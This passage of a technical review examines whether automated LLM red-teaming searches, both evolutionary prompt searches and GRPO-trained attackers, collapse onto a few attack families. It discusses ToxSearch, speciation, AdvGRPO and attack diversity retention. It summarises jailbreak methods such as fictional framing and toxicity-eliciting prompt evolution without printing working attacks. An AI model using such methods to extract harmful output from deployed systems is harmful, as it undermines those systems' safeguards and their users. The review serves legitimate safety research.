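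The proof for clearing depends on how far a string must move to leave a peak's surroundings, not on the peak's height. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt could therefore extend it beyond TwoMax to two opposite peaks of different height and steepness, provided that each string's fitness depends on the nearer peak. If a higher peak also dominates more of the space, their guarantee covers only the highest peak. The analysis of fitness sharing is harder to extend because it depends on the actual fitness values.

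### Separate islands

An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. If each island holds one string and none ever migrates, the islands are equivalent to the independent lines of deterministic crowding. On TwoMax, copying the best string to every island would again let one kind of solution take over the population.

In Sudholt's examples, islands have another benefit: they help the search reach a single difficult solution. One example requires a series of choices between two options that look equally good at first, one of which is a dead end. A single population drifts towards one option each time and eventually ends up in a dead end. Separate runs also fail, because each has to get every choice right by chance. Islands that exchange members at the right interval succeed, because members from islands on the right path replace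 those on stuck islands before the next choice. If the islands exchange members too early, before the dead ends can be detected, they may spread the wrong choice.

In another example, the task is to find a route that uses every edge of a network with *m* edges exactly once. A search makes an unlucky early choice with probability 1/3 and then needs on the order of *m*⁴ steps instead of *m*³. With λ separate islands, the probability that all of them make the unlucky choice is 3^(−λ). Frequent migration removes most of this gain, because the first island to choose can spread its choice to all the others.

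### Selecting evenly across scores

All the niching rules above except crowding need a measure of similarity. In *Fitness Uniform Selection to Preserve Genetic Diversity*, Hutter proposed a rule that needs only fitness scores. It draws a fitness value at random between the lowest and highest in the population, then picks the candidate with the nearest fitness as a parent. If most candidates score poorly and a few score well, the few are far more likely to reproduce than if parents were drawn at random. As they multiply, each one's advantage shrinks, so the best candidates never fill the population and takeover time has no meaning for this rule.

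Hutter illustrates the benefit of fitness-uniform selection with a problem in which a solution needs two rare features, and having only one of them is worse than having neither. If each feature covers 1% of the space, random search needs about 10,000 trials to find the combination. Ordinary selection does no better, because it discards candidates with only one feature. Fitness-uniform selection keeps them and needs 400 to 500 trials. In a red-teaming search, it would keep the weak first drafts that truncation selection discards.

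But the rule protects variety between scores, not among candidates with the same score. Hutter notes that if two peaks have the same height, the broader one may hold many more candidates than the narrower one. Experiments in *Fitness Uniform Optimization* (Hutter and Legg, 2006) showed a related weakness. The rule matched a well-tuned conventional method on small route-planning problems without any tuning of its own, but it did badly on 100 logic problems, each with 150 variables and 645 conditions to satisfy. On the logic problems, the population as a whole was diverse, but the candidates within 20 conditions of the best were less varied than under a strict tournament that picked the best of 12. Hutter and Legg concluded that variety among the good candidates mattered more on these problems than variety across the whole population. It also matters more to a red team that wants several successful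 attacks.

### Rules that change places

A rule's performance on TwoMax is a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere. Sudholt compares results on TwoMax with results on Balance, a function that changes over time. The first half of the string has to be filled with 1s from left to right. The second half offers smaller but easier gains, which alternate between rewarding 1s and rewarding 0s. If the second half contains too many or too few 1s, the string falls into a trap. When the rewards alternate slowly, an unprotected population usually follows the easy gains into a trap.

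| Rule | Both peaks of TwoMax? | Optimum of Balance? |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | No, if the population is small | No |
| No duplicates | No, if the population is small | No |
| One string per score | No | Yes, with about *n* strings or more |
| Deterministic crowding | Yes, with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ) | No |
| Fitness sharing | Yes, with three or more strings | Sometimes (two strings, combined with crowding) |

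Crowding fails on Balance because every line of descent can enter a trap, and nearly all of them do. Allowing only one string per score works because it limits how many strings the trap can hold. Once the population contains a string for every score available in the trap, new strings there can only replace existing ones, and the rest of the population can search elsewhere. Sudholt concludes that a rule that performs well on one function may not do so on the other. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt tested nine rules on a broader family of functions in *Empirical Analysis of Diversity-preserving Mechanisms on Example Landscapes for Multimodal Optimisation* because it was unclear which rule was best.

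In red teaming, a judge's consistent errors can be a trap of this kind. If attacks that exploit one of these errors are easy to find, separate lineages can all converge on them.

### From strings to prompts

None of these theorems applies directly to attack prompts. The sharing and clearing results rely on a distance that separates the two slopes, and researchers have no agreed equivalent for attack families. Hutter and Legg point out that candidates with very different encodings may do the same thing, and that no general method can decide whether two evolved computer programs do. Shelar and Desell compared two text distances and found that they grouped prompts differently. A sharing rule based on topic would not stop a single attack family from taking over. The clearing result with a radius of 1 is a simple, proven example of the same danger.

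Deterministic crowding avoids this difficulty because the software only has to record each prompt's parent. But it depends on rewrites staying in the same family. If the rewriting model tends to steer every prompt towards the same approach, the lines of descent become alike even without competing. The method also keeps weak lines, whose prompts may never succeed however often the software rewrites them.

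Real targets also have an unknown number of weaknesses, and some are harder to find than others. On TwoMax, ten lines are enough because each peak attracts half of them. If an attack family attracts only 5% of lines, ten independent lines miss it 60% of the time, and a search needs 45 lines for a 90% chance of finding it. If the family attracts 1%, the search needs 230 lines for the same chance.

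Those lines must share the query budget. Shelar and Desell's 2,000 evaluations would give 200 to each of ten lines, but fewer than nine to each of 230. For comparison, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved a bound of about 25,000 evaluations for ten strings of 100 digits. A language model can change much more than one digit in a single rewrite, so prompts may need far fewer steps, but no theorem establishes how many.

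TwoMax is also unusually informative because every correct digit raises the score, whereas Deep and colleagues saw long stretches of scores near zero. While all scores are zero, fitness sharing has no effect, because zero divided by any crowd size is still zero. Crowding accepts every child that ties with its parent, so each lineage changes at random until one finds an attack that works.

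## Do evolutionary attack searches narrow in practice?

There are far fewer experiments on real attack searches than theorems about strings of digits. The most detailed experiments come from two researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who built an evolutionary search for toxic replies, saw an early version narrow, and then tried several ways to keep it broad.

### A search that settled on one topic

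*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell) evolves questions that lead a language model to give toxic answers. Each run starts with 100 harmful questions from published collections. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, both rewrites the questions and answers them. Google's Perspective API, which rates how rude or abusive a text is, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the search uses this score as the fitness. It tests each question only once.

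Shelar and Desell report that early versions of their system, which kept the population at a fixed size, quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. This fits the textbook description of premature convergence, since the population became uniform without reaching a good solution. But they mention the result only to explain a design choice, and they give no figures.

To fix this, they let the population grow and set the cutoffs relative to the best score so far. A prompt is elite if it scores at least 70% of the best, and the search deletes prompts that score 3% of the best or less. If the best score is 0.40, every prompt that scores at least 0.28 is elite, however many there are, so a successful topic cannot push out another just by taking up the elite places. It can still do so by raising the best score. If the best rises to 0.60, the cutoff rises to 0.42, and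 another topic's prompts that score 0.35 are no longer elite.

The search usually picks one elite parent and one from outside the elite, and at least a third of parents come from outside the elite even when it concentrates on its best prompts. This selection is much milder than truncation-and-copy. How strict it was in practice is less clear. The pseudocode defines the elite as the top 30% of the population by rank. But Shelar and Desell also write that they removed non-elite prompts throughout their runs, which is hard to reconcile with using those prompts as parents.

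Each of the search's 12 ways of rewriting or combining prompts lowered toxicity on average, by between 0.06 and 0.18. Only 2% to 8% of attempts produced a prompt that went straight into the elite. The method with the highest rate gave the rewriting model the ten most toxic prompts so far and had it write another. The most toxic prompts can therefore influence the next generation as examples as well as parents, and Shelar and Desell suspect that this may make overfitting worse.

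### Adding species

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) presents ToxSearch-S, a new version of ToxSearch that divides the population into species, which are groups of similar prompts. The distance between two prompts depends 70% on their embeddings and 30% on how the Perspective API rates the replies on eight attributes. A new prompt joins a species if it is within 0.25 of the species' best member, called the leader. A prompt that is too far from every leader goes into a reserve and may later help found a new species. A species can hold up to 25 prompts, and it stops supplying parents after seven generations without progress. The 25-prompt cap works much like the niche capacity in clearing, because it limits how large a successful group can grow.

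The search ran five times with species and five times without, for 50 generations each. The highest toxicity in any run was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The gain was confined to the highest scores, since the 95th percentile was 0.30 with species and 0.31 without. Software that sorts texts into topics found more topics in the version with species, and a more even spread across them.

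The gap in peak toxicity is probably less reliable than it looks. Each peak is one prompt's score on one reply, taken from the best of five runs. In the original ToxSearch experiments, ten runs of the plain search with the same cutoffs and number of generations produced a prompt that scored 0.60. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, but a baseline of 0.60 would halve the gap. Shelar and Desell also report a maximum score of 1.0 for ToxSearch-S, which is inconsistent with a peak of 0.73.

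Runs with the same number of generations can also use different numbers of queries. In the pseudocode for the plain search, two parents yield up to 22 new prompts and three up to 36, so the total depends on how often the search picks three parents.

The evidence on breadth has a similar weakness. The topic count for the version with species included the reserve, which holds prompts that fit no species, so some extra breadth is to be expected. Shelar and Desell also found that leaders of different species were on average 1.93 times as far apart as members of the same species. But they measured this with embeddings, which also account for most of the distance used to form the species, so some separation was guaranteed.

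### Four ways of forming species

The later study, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, fixed the query budget at 2,000 evaluations per run. Shelar and Desell ran five configurations ten times each, starting every run from the same 50 questions. Llama 3.1 8B was again both attacker and target. Fitness was now the score from OpenAI's moderation tool for "illicit" content, a category that covers advice on wrongdoing.

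Four configurations used species, combining each of two distances, embedding and implication, with each of two ways of forming groups. Under leader grouping, a prompt joins a species if it is close to the best member. Under chain grouping, it only needs to be close to one well-connected member, so a species can include prompts that have little in common but are linked by a series of neighbours. The fifth configuration was plain ToxSearch, which chooses parents from a single elite pool without regard to species.

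| Configuration | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, chain grouping | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Implication, chain grouping | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Embeddings, leader grouping | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Implication, leader grouping | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – |

All four configurations with species had a higher median than the plain search, but results varied a lot between runs. With embeddings, chain grouping beat leader grouping by an estimated 0.050, with a 95% interval from −0.113 to 0.215. With implication, the difference was 0.156, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.315. Both intervals include zero. Shelar and Desell give no interval for the comparison with the plain search, which would show whether species help at all. Leader grouping also retires surplus prompts from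 breeding, while chain grouping keeps every prompt in the pool, so any difference between the two may not be due to grouping alone.

Grouping prompts into species did not stop the best prompts from becoming more alike. Shelar and Desell measured, with an embedding model that was not used to form the species, the average distance between the top 50 prompts. This distance fell in every configuration, and neither grouping method consistently slowed the fall.

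Some of that fall was unavoidable. After the first 50 evaluations, the top 50 prompts are the 50 starting questions, which came from four separate collections. Later, the top 50 are mostly descendants of those questions, and related prompts tend to resemble each other. The fall shows that the search concentrated on part of its starting range, but not whether it missed good attacks elsewhere.

### One species and a high score

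Judged by its own species grouping, the population collapsed in the configuration that combined implication with chain grouping. In the median run, 99.5% of the grouped prompts belonged to one species, and in four of the ten runs all of them did. Yet median fitness was 0.80, level with the best of the other configurations.

The rules for choosing parents may explain this. About a third of the prompts belonged to no species, and the search treats these ungrouped prompts as one more group that can supply parents. If the dominant species went seven generations without improving, it stopped supplying parents, and the ungrouped prompts could take over that role. Shelar and Desell do not test this explanation, but it would account for where the best prompts turned up.

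In this configuration, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9. They covered seven topics, but 34 of them, about half, came from a single starting question about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. If the 50 starting questions had contributed equally, each would have accounted for one or two, so this is an example of takeover in a real attack search. When Shelar and Desell inspected one run, they found rewordings of the SQL-injection question and of a question about phishing.

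With embeddings and chain grouping, by contrast, 21 species had a best member above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. High scores were therefore available on many topics, so the target did not force the other configuration to concentrate on so few. Median fitness was 0.80 in both configurations, so it does not show this difference.

The contrast between 20 topics and seven is probably exaggerated, though. The analysis counts each species once, by its best member, but counts every ungrouped prompt separately. If the 34 prompts about SQL injection had formed a species, they would have counted as one. The large species in the collapsed configuration also counts only once per run, even if it contains high-scoring prompts on other topics. In a separate analysis that weights each group by its number of members, the collapsed configuration was still narrower. Its prompts were mainly about cyber abuse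 and fraud, while the other configuration also had more prompts about violence, weapons and privacy.

The median run had only three species whose best member reached 0.8, so the 20 topics must also come from several runs combined. Even in the configuration that looked broadest, a typical run was therefore much narrower than the combined results.

More species did not mean more varied prompts either. The configuration using embeddings with leader grouping had the most species, 89, but its top prompts were not reliably more diverse than those of configurations with fewer. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness together with population structure, semantic diversity and coverage of topics or behaviours.

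### Limits of these experiments

All this evidence concerns topics and ancestry, but a red team also needs to know about attack families. ToxSearch can change the content of a request as well as its phrasing. Some of its rewriting methods negate a question, swap words for their opposites or add a harmful theme. A prompt's fitness can therefore rise because the request has become more harmful, even if the prompt is no better at getting around the model's refusals. The number of topics in a population may also be very different from the number of attack families.

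The fitness is also a moderation score, so a high value means that a classifier rated the reply as toxic or illicit, not that the jailbreak was verified. Shelar and Desell list independent safety judgements as future work. Because the target samples its replies and each prompt gets only one trial, the top 50 of 2,000 prompts will include some that scored high by chance.

The target was one small model, which also wrote the attacks. Shelar and Desell tried 437 elite prompts from the original ToxSearch on six other models, where average toxicity fell from 0.34 to between 0.16 and 0.24. Some of that drop was probably regression to the mean, because the search had chosen these prompts for single high scores on Llama 3.1 8B. But the drop also suggests that which prompts come to dominate the population depends on the target, so the search might narrow more or less against another model.

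None of these searches uses pure truncation-and-copy selection. Takeover calculations suggest that a strict cutoff would narrow the population faster than these milder rules, but the experiments did not include one.

### "Strategy collapse" elsewhere

Many researchers describe the same problem under names such as mode collapse. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it "strategy collapse", in which automated attackers over-exploit whatever has already worked and so converge on a few well-known patterns, such as role-playing.

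The STAR paper compared 500 strategies from AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds a library of strategies from experience, with 500 from STAR, which generates strategies by altering a language model's internal activity. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies had an average cosine distance of 0.32 and fell into 84 clusters, compared with 0.51 and 198 clusters for STAR's. They also had much closer neighbours, at an average distance of 0.14 against 0.35. The remaining measures differed far less. Under a different clustering, two randomly chosen strategies were in different clusters 94.7% of the time for AutoDAN-Turbo and 95.5% for STAR. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies were clearly more repetitive, but "collapse" seems a strong word for a set that still spans many clusters. Comparing two finished sets also cannot show whether either one narrowed during the search.

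In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared attack strategies before and after a search. They gave 100 STAR strategies to GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates prompts and uses the target's responses to find the effective ones, then measured the resulting top 100 strategies. The number of clusters fell from 67 to 43, while the attack success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.83 to 0.87 on GPT-4 Turbo.

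The average distance between strategies fell only from 0.497 to 0.474. The two results are compatible because the clustering counts a strategy unlike any other as its own cluster. If near-copies of successful strategies replace some of these isolated strategies, the number of clusters drops sharply while most pairs of strategies remain far apart. This is the clearest measurement of an attack search narrowing as it improves, but the evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each measure and do not show how much the result varies between runs.

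*AgenticRed*, which evolves whole red-teaming systems, reports that over ten generations against Llama 2 7B, the winning systems used attack templates and genetic operators in all ten generations and suppressed refusals in eight. Embeddings of the programs were also similar across generations. The paper suggests this happens because the model that writes the systems learned from the existing red-teaming literature and keeps returning to it.

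*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collects further cases of narrowing from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read. In one system, PIMiner, two of seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples that guide new attacks, compared with 29% under an even split. Other researchers, including Tava (2026) in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, have measured narrowing in attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

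Some papers assume that attack searches narrow without measuring it. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, states that language models used as attackers suffer from mode collapse, and proposes an archive of varied attacks as a remedy. But the experiments include no ordinary evolutionary search, so they cannot show that one would have collapsed or that the archive prevented it. Shelar and Desell write that earlier work has shown automated attacks collapsing onto a single trick, but they cite two works about tuning prompts and describe neither as an attack method.

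The usual measurements can also miss narrowing. *REPRO* (2026), an evolutionary attack search, tracks the average embedding distance in its population but also uses 15 templates to vary prompt structure. The paper's stated reason is that a population can look diverse by embeddings even when every prompt is of medium length and has the harmful request in the middle.

### Changing the strength of selection

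A direct test would be to run the same attack search several times, keeping a different fraction of the population each time, and count the attack families that remain. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, but several have varied a related factor.

*AgenticRed* reports that the best result was 6% lower when the search wrote only one candidate system per generation, which removes the competition between candidates. This shows that selection helped the search find strong attacks, but the comparison covers only success. Measuring how similar the systems were in each version would have shown whether selection also made them more alike.

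Zhang and colleagues varied the starting population by choosing four sets of 35 persona prompts from a pool of 65: the most varied, the least varied, the most often refused and the least often refused. They ran 20 generations from each set against GPT-4o mini and concluded that varied starting prompts mattered more than a low initial refusal rate. So a lack of variety, whatever its cause, can hinder an attack search.

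The closest comparison in red teaming comes from ASPIRE, a system that counts a vulnerability as a distinct combination of consequence, method and environment. Damianakis and Psounis report that a version that only exploited known successes had a higher attack success rate, the usual measure, than a version that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but found less than a third as many unique vulnerabilities (24 against 81). However, they compared two extremes of search strategy, which is not the same as changing a survival fraction.

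Outside red teaming, *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a genetic search for prompts in which most candidates become similar and most mutations stop helping. The remedies tested include choosing parents at random instead of by tournament, restarting part of the population, and fitness sharing. These remedies had their own shortcomings on a task of rating Yelp reviews with GPT-2.

A study of model compression gives the clearest figures on selection and diversity. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search that chooses how many bits to use to store each part of a model. Diversity, measured as the average number of parts on which two candidates differ, fell from 70.8 to 14.8 over 30 generations under tournament selection, but only to 69.9 under random sampling. Tournament selection lowered the model's average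 prediction error from 3.774 to 3.739, while random sampling did not improve on the best starting candidate. A third rule, Alternis, ended in between, with a diversity of 30.2 and an error of 3.768. The pattern matches the theory, but the study presents it as an association because the complete searches may have differed in more than selection pressure.

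## Is selection the cause of the narrowing?

Selection can leave a search with many versions of one attack, but so can the rewriting model, the seed prompts, the judge and the target. Most studies of attack searches vary none of these four. The best causal evidence comes from attackers trained by reinforcement learning, because researchers have changed parts of that training separately and compared the results.

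### Rival causes

Selection by success may cause the narrowing, since it lets the highest-scoring attack family take over. The model that writes the variants may also contribute by steering every prompt towards the same approach. A narrow seed set is a third possible cause. If 45 of 50 seed prompts use one approach, that approach may dominate the final population more because of the seeds than the search.

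The judge may be biased towards one kind of reply. If developers train the target against the attacks while the search is running, the target may learn to resist all but a few families of attacks. The target may also have one dominant weakness, in which case a narrow result is accurate.

Several of these causes can operate together. A biased judge and a dominant weakness both need selection to cause narrowing, because higher scores help a family spread only if the search favours high scorers. An experiment therefore has to establish whether the narrowing depends on this preference and, if so, why some families score higher than others.

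### Rewriting without selection

One way to isolate a rewriting model's tendencies is to have it rewrite its own output repeatedly without scoring anything. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, did this with short computer programs that steer an agent around a grid. A language model changed a program over 300 steps, and every valid change became the starting point for the next. The researchers counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct skeletons, which are programs with their specific actions, directions and conditions left blank.

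They ran 150 chains using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 differently worded instructions. The median chain visited about ten skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. In one chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. A conventional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 skeletons in the same number of steps, so the small programming language was not what limited the language model.

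The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Over 30 chains each, one instruction led to an average of 140 skeletons and another to 1.7. Gurkan and colleagues could not easily predict which wordings would work, because instructions with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results. Results also varied by model, from as few as one skeleton with Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, although each combination of model and instruction had only one chain.

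Program skeletons are roughly analogous to attack families, so a search could plausibly lose families because of its rewriting model alone. But these counts describe single chains, and a population of many chains could stay varied if separate chains settle on different skeletons. Attack prompts may also behave differently from programs in a small artificial language.

### How rewarding successes resembles selection

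The experiments on trained attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each behaviour, the attacker model writes a group of attacks, and each attack *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of attacks with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

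As in an evolutionary search, an attack's effect on the next round depends on how it compares with its rivals. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a case in which the match is exact. Suppose a model chooses option *i* with probability *w*ᵢ and the option earns an average reward *r*ᵢ. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of each training step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, changes *w*ᵢ at the rate

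*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*)

where *R̄* is the average reward over all options. This is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. Options with equal rewards keep the same ratio to each other. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the model still concentrates on the best options, but the ratios among equally good ones can change.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) works out how the shares of different output types change under GRPO in a simplified model where each type is either right or wrong. A right type's share of the right outputs grows if it is larger than the sum of the squared shares of all the right types. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.38, so only the first type grows, although it is no better than the others. This continues until the right type that was most common at the start has replaced the other right types. In truncation-and-copy, equally good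 families lose members only through drift, so any of them can take over. GRPO therefore has a tendency to narrow that evolutionary search lacks.

Rad and colleagues also found a counterpart of drift. A finite group of samples adds random fluctuations that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. In their model, random errors by the judge slow learning but do not change its outcome, as long as the judge accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. However, the model assumes the same error rate for every right output, so it does not cover a judge that favours one attack family.

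A copied prompt affects only its own descendants, whereas GRPO changes the weights that the attacker uses for every behaviour, so a framing that works for one request can spread to all of them. GRPO also cannot reinforce an attack that the model never writes. If each attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a particular family, an attacker producing 1,536 attacks per update would write one from that family only about once every six or seven updates.

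GRPO can reduce variety even when rewards contain no information. It usually includes clipping, which stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability further once it has moved that way by a set proportion, often 20%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how clipping affects entropy under random rewards. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens. In their analysis, the tokens that reach the limits tend to be rarer than average. The upper limit lowers entropy by holding back rare tokens that are gaining probability, while the lower limit raises it by protecting rare tokens that are losing probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping lowers entropy overall under random rewards.

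Giving random rewards in reinforcement learning corresponds to choosing survivors at random in a population-based search. A fall in variety under GRPO by itself therefore does not show that selection caused it.

### AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, June 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method that uses GRPO to train an attacker, either alone or in alternation with a defender. In the paper's tests against GPT-4.1, training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's single-turn success rate from 23.3% to 79.1% on held-out requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. But the attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of framings.

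Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token-level entropy. One adds a bonus to the training objective when entropy over the first five tokens falls below a limit, on the theory that the opening determines the strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it so that they cancel out. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, one with each remedy and one with neither. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per request.

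The entropy bonus increased the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. The other method kept entropy stable and success at 83.8%, but the average distance stayed at 0.30. In the samples the researchers read, the attacker using this method and the one without a remedy almost always presented the request as part of a work of fiction. The attacker with the bonus varied the setting more, but still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

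Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rewards. GRPO reinforces whatever framing reliably works, and nothing in the reward favours alternatives. Their results fit this explanation. The defender, GPT-4.1, did not change during training, so defender adaptation cannot have caused the narrow framings in this experiment. Keeping token entropy stable did not broaden the attacks, which suggests that the entropy loss from clipping is not the main cause.

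However, the comparison does not include the untrained attacker, so it does not show how much training reduced diversity. The reward also depended partly on GPT-4.1's rating of how well each attack followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. That rating could narrow the attacks regardless of which framings worked best on the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but did not try it.

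They also tested Qwen2.5-7B as a defender, after training it in alternation with the 14-billion-parameter attacker. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. AdvGame is an earlier co-training method that uses a different learning algorithm.

| Benchmark | Before training | AdvGRPO | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
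| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

AdvGRPO cut attack success by at least three quarters on the first three benchmarks but by only 39% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that circulated among users. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the attacker's narrow range may explain this weakness on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They did not test this by comparing defenders trained on narrow attacks with defenders trained on varied ones. Other parts of the training may also matter. When they skipped the attacker's preliminary training, attack success on DAN, averaged over three runs, rose from 22.9% to 29.4%, a difference only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

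### Attack diversity retention

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026), also from Microsoft, studied the same problem with a simpler reward. In the first of two studies, Tava gave the attacker 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the attacker's instructions described no strategies. A reward for following strategies therefore can't explain any narrowing in that study.

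The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, the defender was Phi-4-mini, and the judge was a classifier from HarmBench. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours and then received one update. The defender received an update after every second iteration. Three runs with different random seeds each completed 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

To measure narrowing, Tava defined attack diversity retention (ADR). At each checkpoint *u*, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours that are not used in training. For each behaviour *b*, *d_b*(*u*) is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of valid attacks. Checkpoint 0 is the untrained attacker, and

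ADR(*u*) = Σ *d_b*(*u*) / Σ *d_b*(0)

where both sums cover the behaviours with at least two valid attacks at both checkpoints. A value of 1 means that attacks on the same behaviour are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread.

At the final check, the three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial spread. Success on the first attempt against the original defender had risen from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two runs, ADR rose before it declined, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11 in the three runs.

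Part of the decline may be due to attacks getting longer. Average length grew from about 220 characters to 410, 258 and 431, and longer attacks were already closer together in embedding space before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR at the final check was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals around these values stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, the threshold set in advance for a clear loss of diversity. The reported intervals may be too optimistic, because training ended earlier than planned, after checkpoints had shown low diversity in every run.

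ADR does not directly measure the variety of attack families. An automatic labelling method assigned each successful attack to one of seven families. At the last update, hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, accounted for 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other families each accounted for 17% to 30%. Yet ADR was nearly the same in both runs, at 0.64 and 0.62. An ADR of 0.6 can therefore mean that one family dominates, or that the attacks within several families have become more alike.

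### Freezing the defender

The second study looked for the cause of the narrowing in the training loop. Tava trained three attackers for 24 iterations each, with the same random seed. One trained against an updating defender as before, one against a frozen defender, and one against an updating defender at half the learning rate.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
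| ADR after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| ADR after 24, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 iterations | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The frozen-defender run lost about as much diversity as the co-trained run, so narrowing does not require an adapting defender. Tava concludes that updating the defender delays narrowing by about six iterations. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because the three earlier co-trained runs fell below 0.75 at about the same point as the frozen-defender run. The co-trained run in the second study may have narrowed unusually late.

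Halving the learning rate slowed both the narrowing and the rise in attack success. Among checkpoints where 40% to 60% of attacks succeeded, the run with the halved rate had a lower average ADR than the co-trained run. Its higher ADR at iteration 24 may therefore be mostly due to slower training progress.

Each version was run with one seed, so chance could account for much of the difference between them. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings until the defender's first update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The frozen-defender run also had two unusually large early updates, which may have made it start narrowing sooner.

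### Signs of selection

Selection can steer a population only if similar attacks tend to have similar results. Tava tested this by matching each new attack to the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous iteration. In iterations 2 to 12, attacks whose match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others. In later iterations the gap was 10 to 14 points. The gap was about the same with a frozen defender and did not shrink noticeably after defender updates.

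Tava also found, using records from the three earlier runs, that successful attacks were closer together on average than all valid attacks on the same behaviours. This was true after each of the 72 updates. If success had nothing to do with content, the successful attacks would have been about as spread out as the whole group. The 72 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only three attackers and each update builds on the last.

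The family labels are also evidence of selection. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of all attacks but 10% to 18% of successes, so it succeeded more often than average. By the last three updates, it made up between 41% and 74% of all attacks. The attacker's initial habits would not predict that such a rare family would become common, and neither would GRPO's tendency to favour whichever of several equally good types is already common. The family's final share was also larger in runs where its early advantage was larger, although with only three runs this could be chance.

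Other families did not follow this pattern reliably. If selection were driving the changes, a family over-represented among successes should have grown in the next iteration. The correlation between over-representation and growth was close to zero in the earlier runs (−0.01 to 0.15) and higher in the three newer runs (0.30 to 0.65).

Random sampling probably contributed little to the narrowing. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from those with a nonzero advantage. In the earlier runs, the family shares in this sample differed from those in the full set by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

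A single dominant weakness does not fit the results well either, because the defender was vulnerable to several kinds of attack while the attacker concentrated on one. Late in training, more than 80% of attacks in the co-trained run shared the same four-word opening. They succeeded 62% of the time, but attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time. The frozen-defender run showed a similar pattern. Some attacks with different openings may have used the same approach, but in the third earlier run, four attack families each supplied a substantial share of successes.

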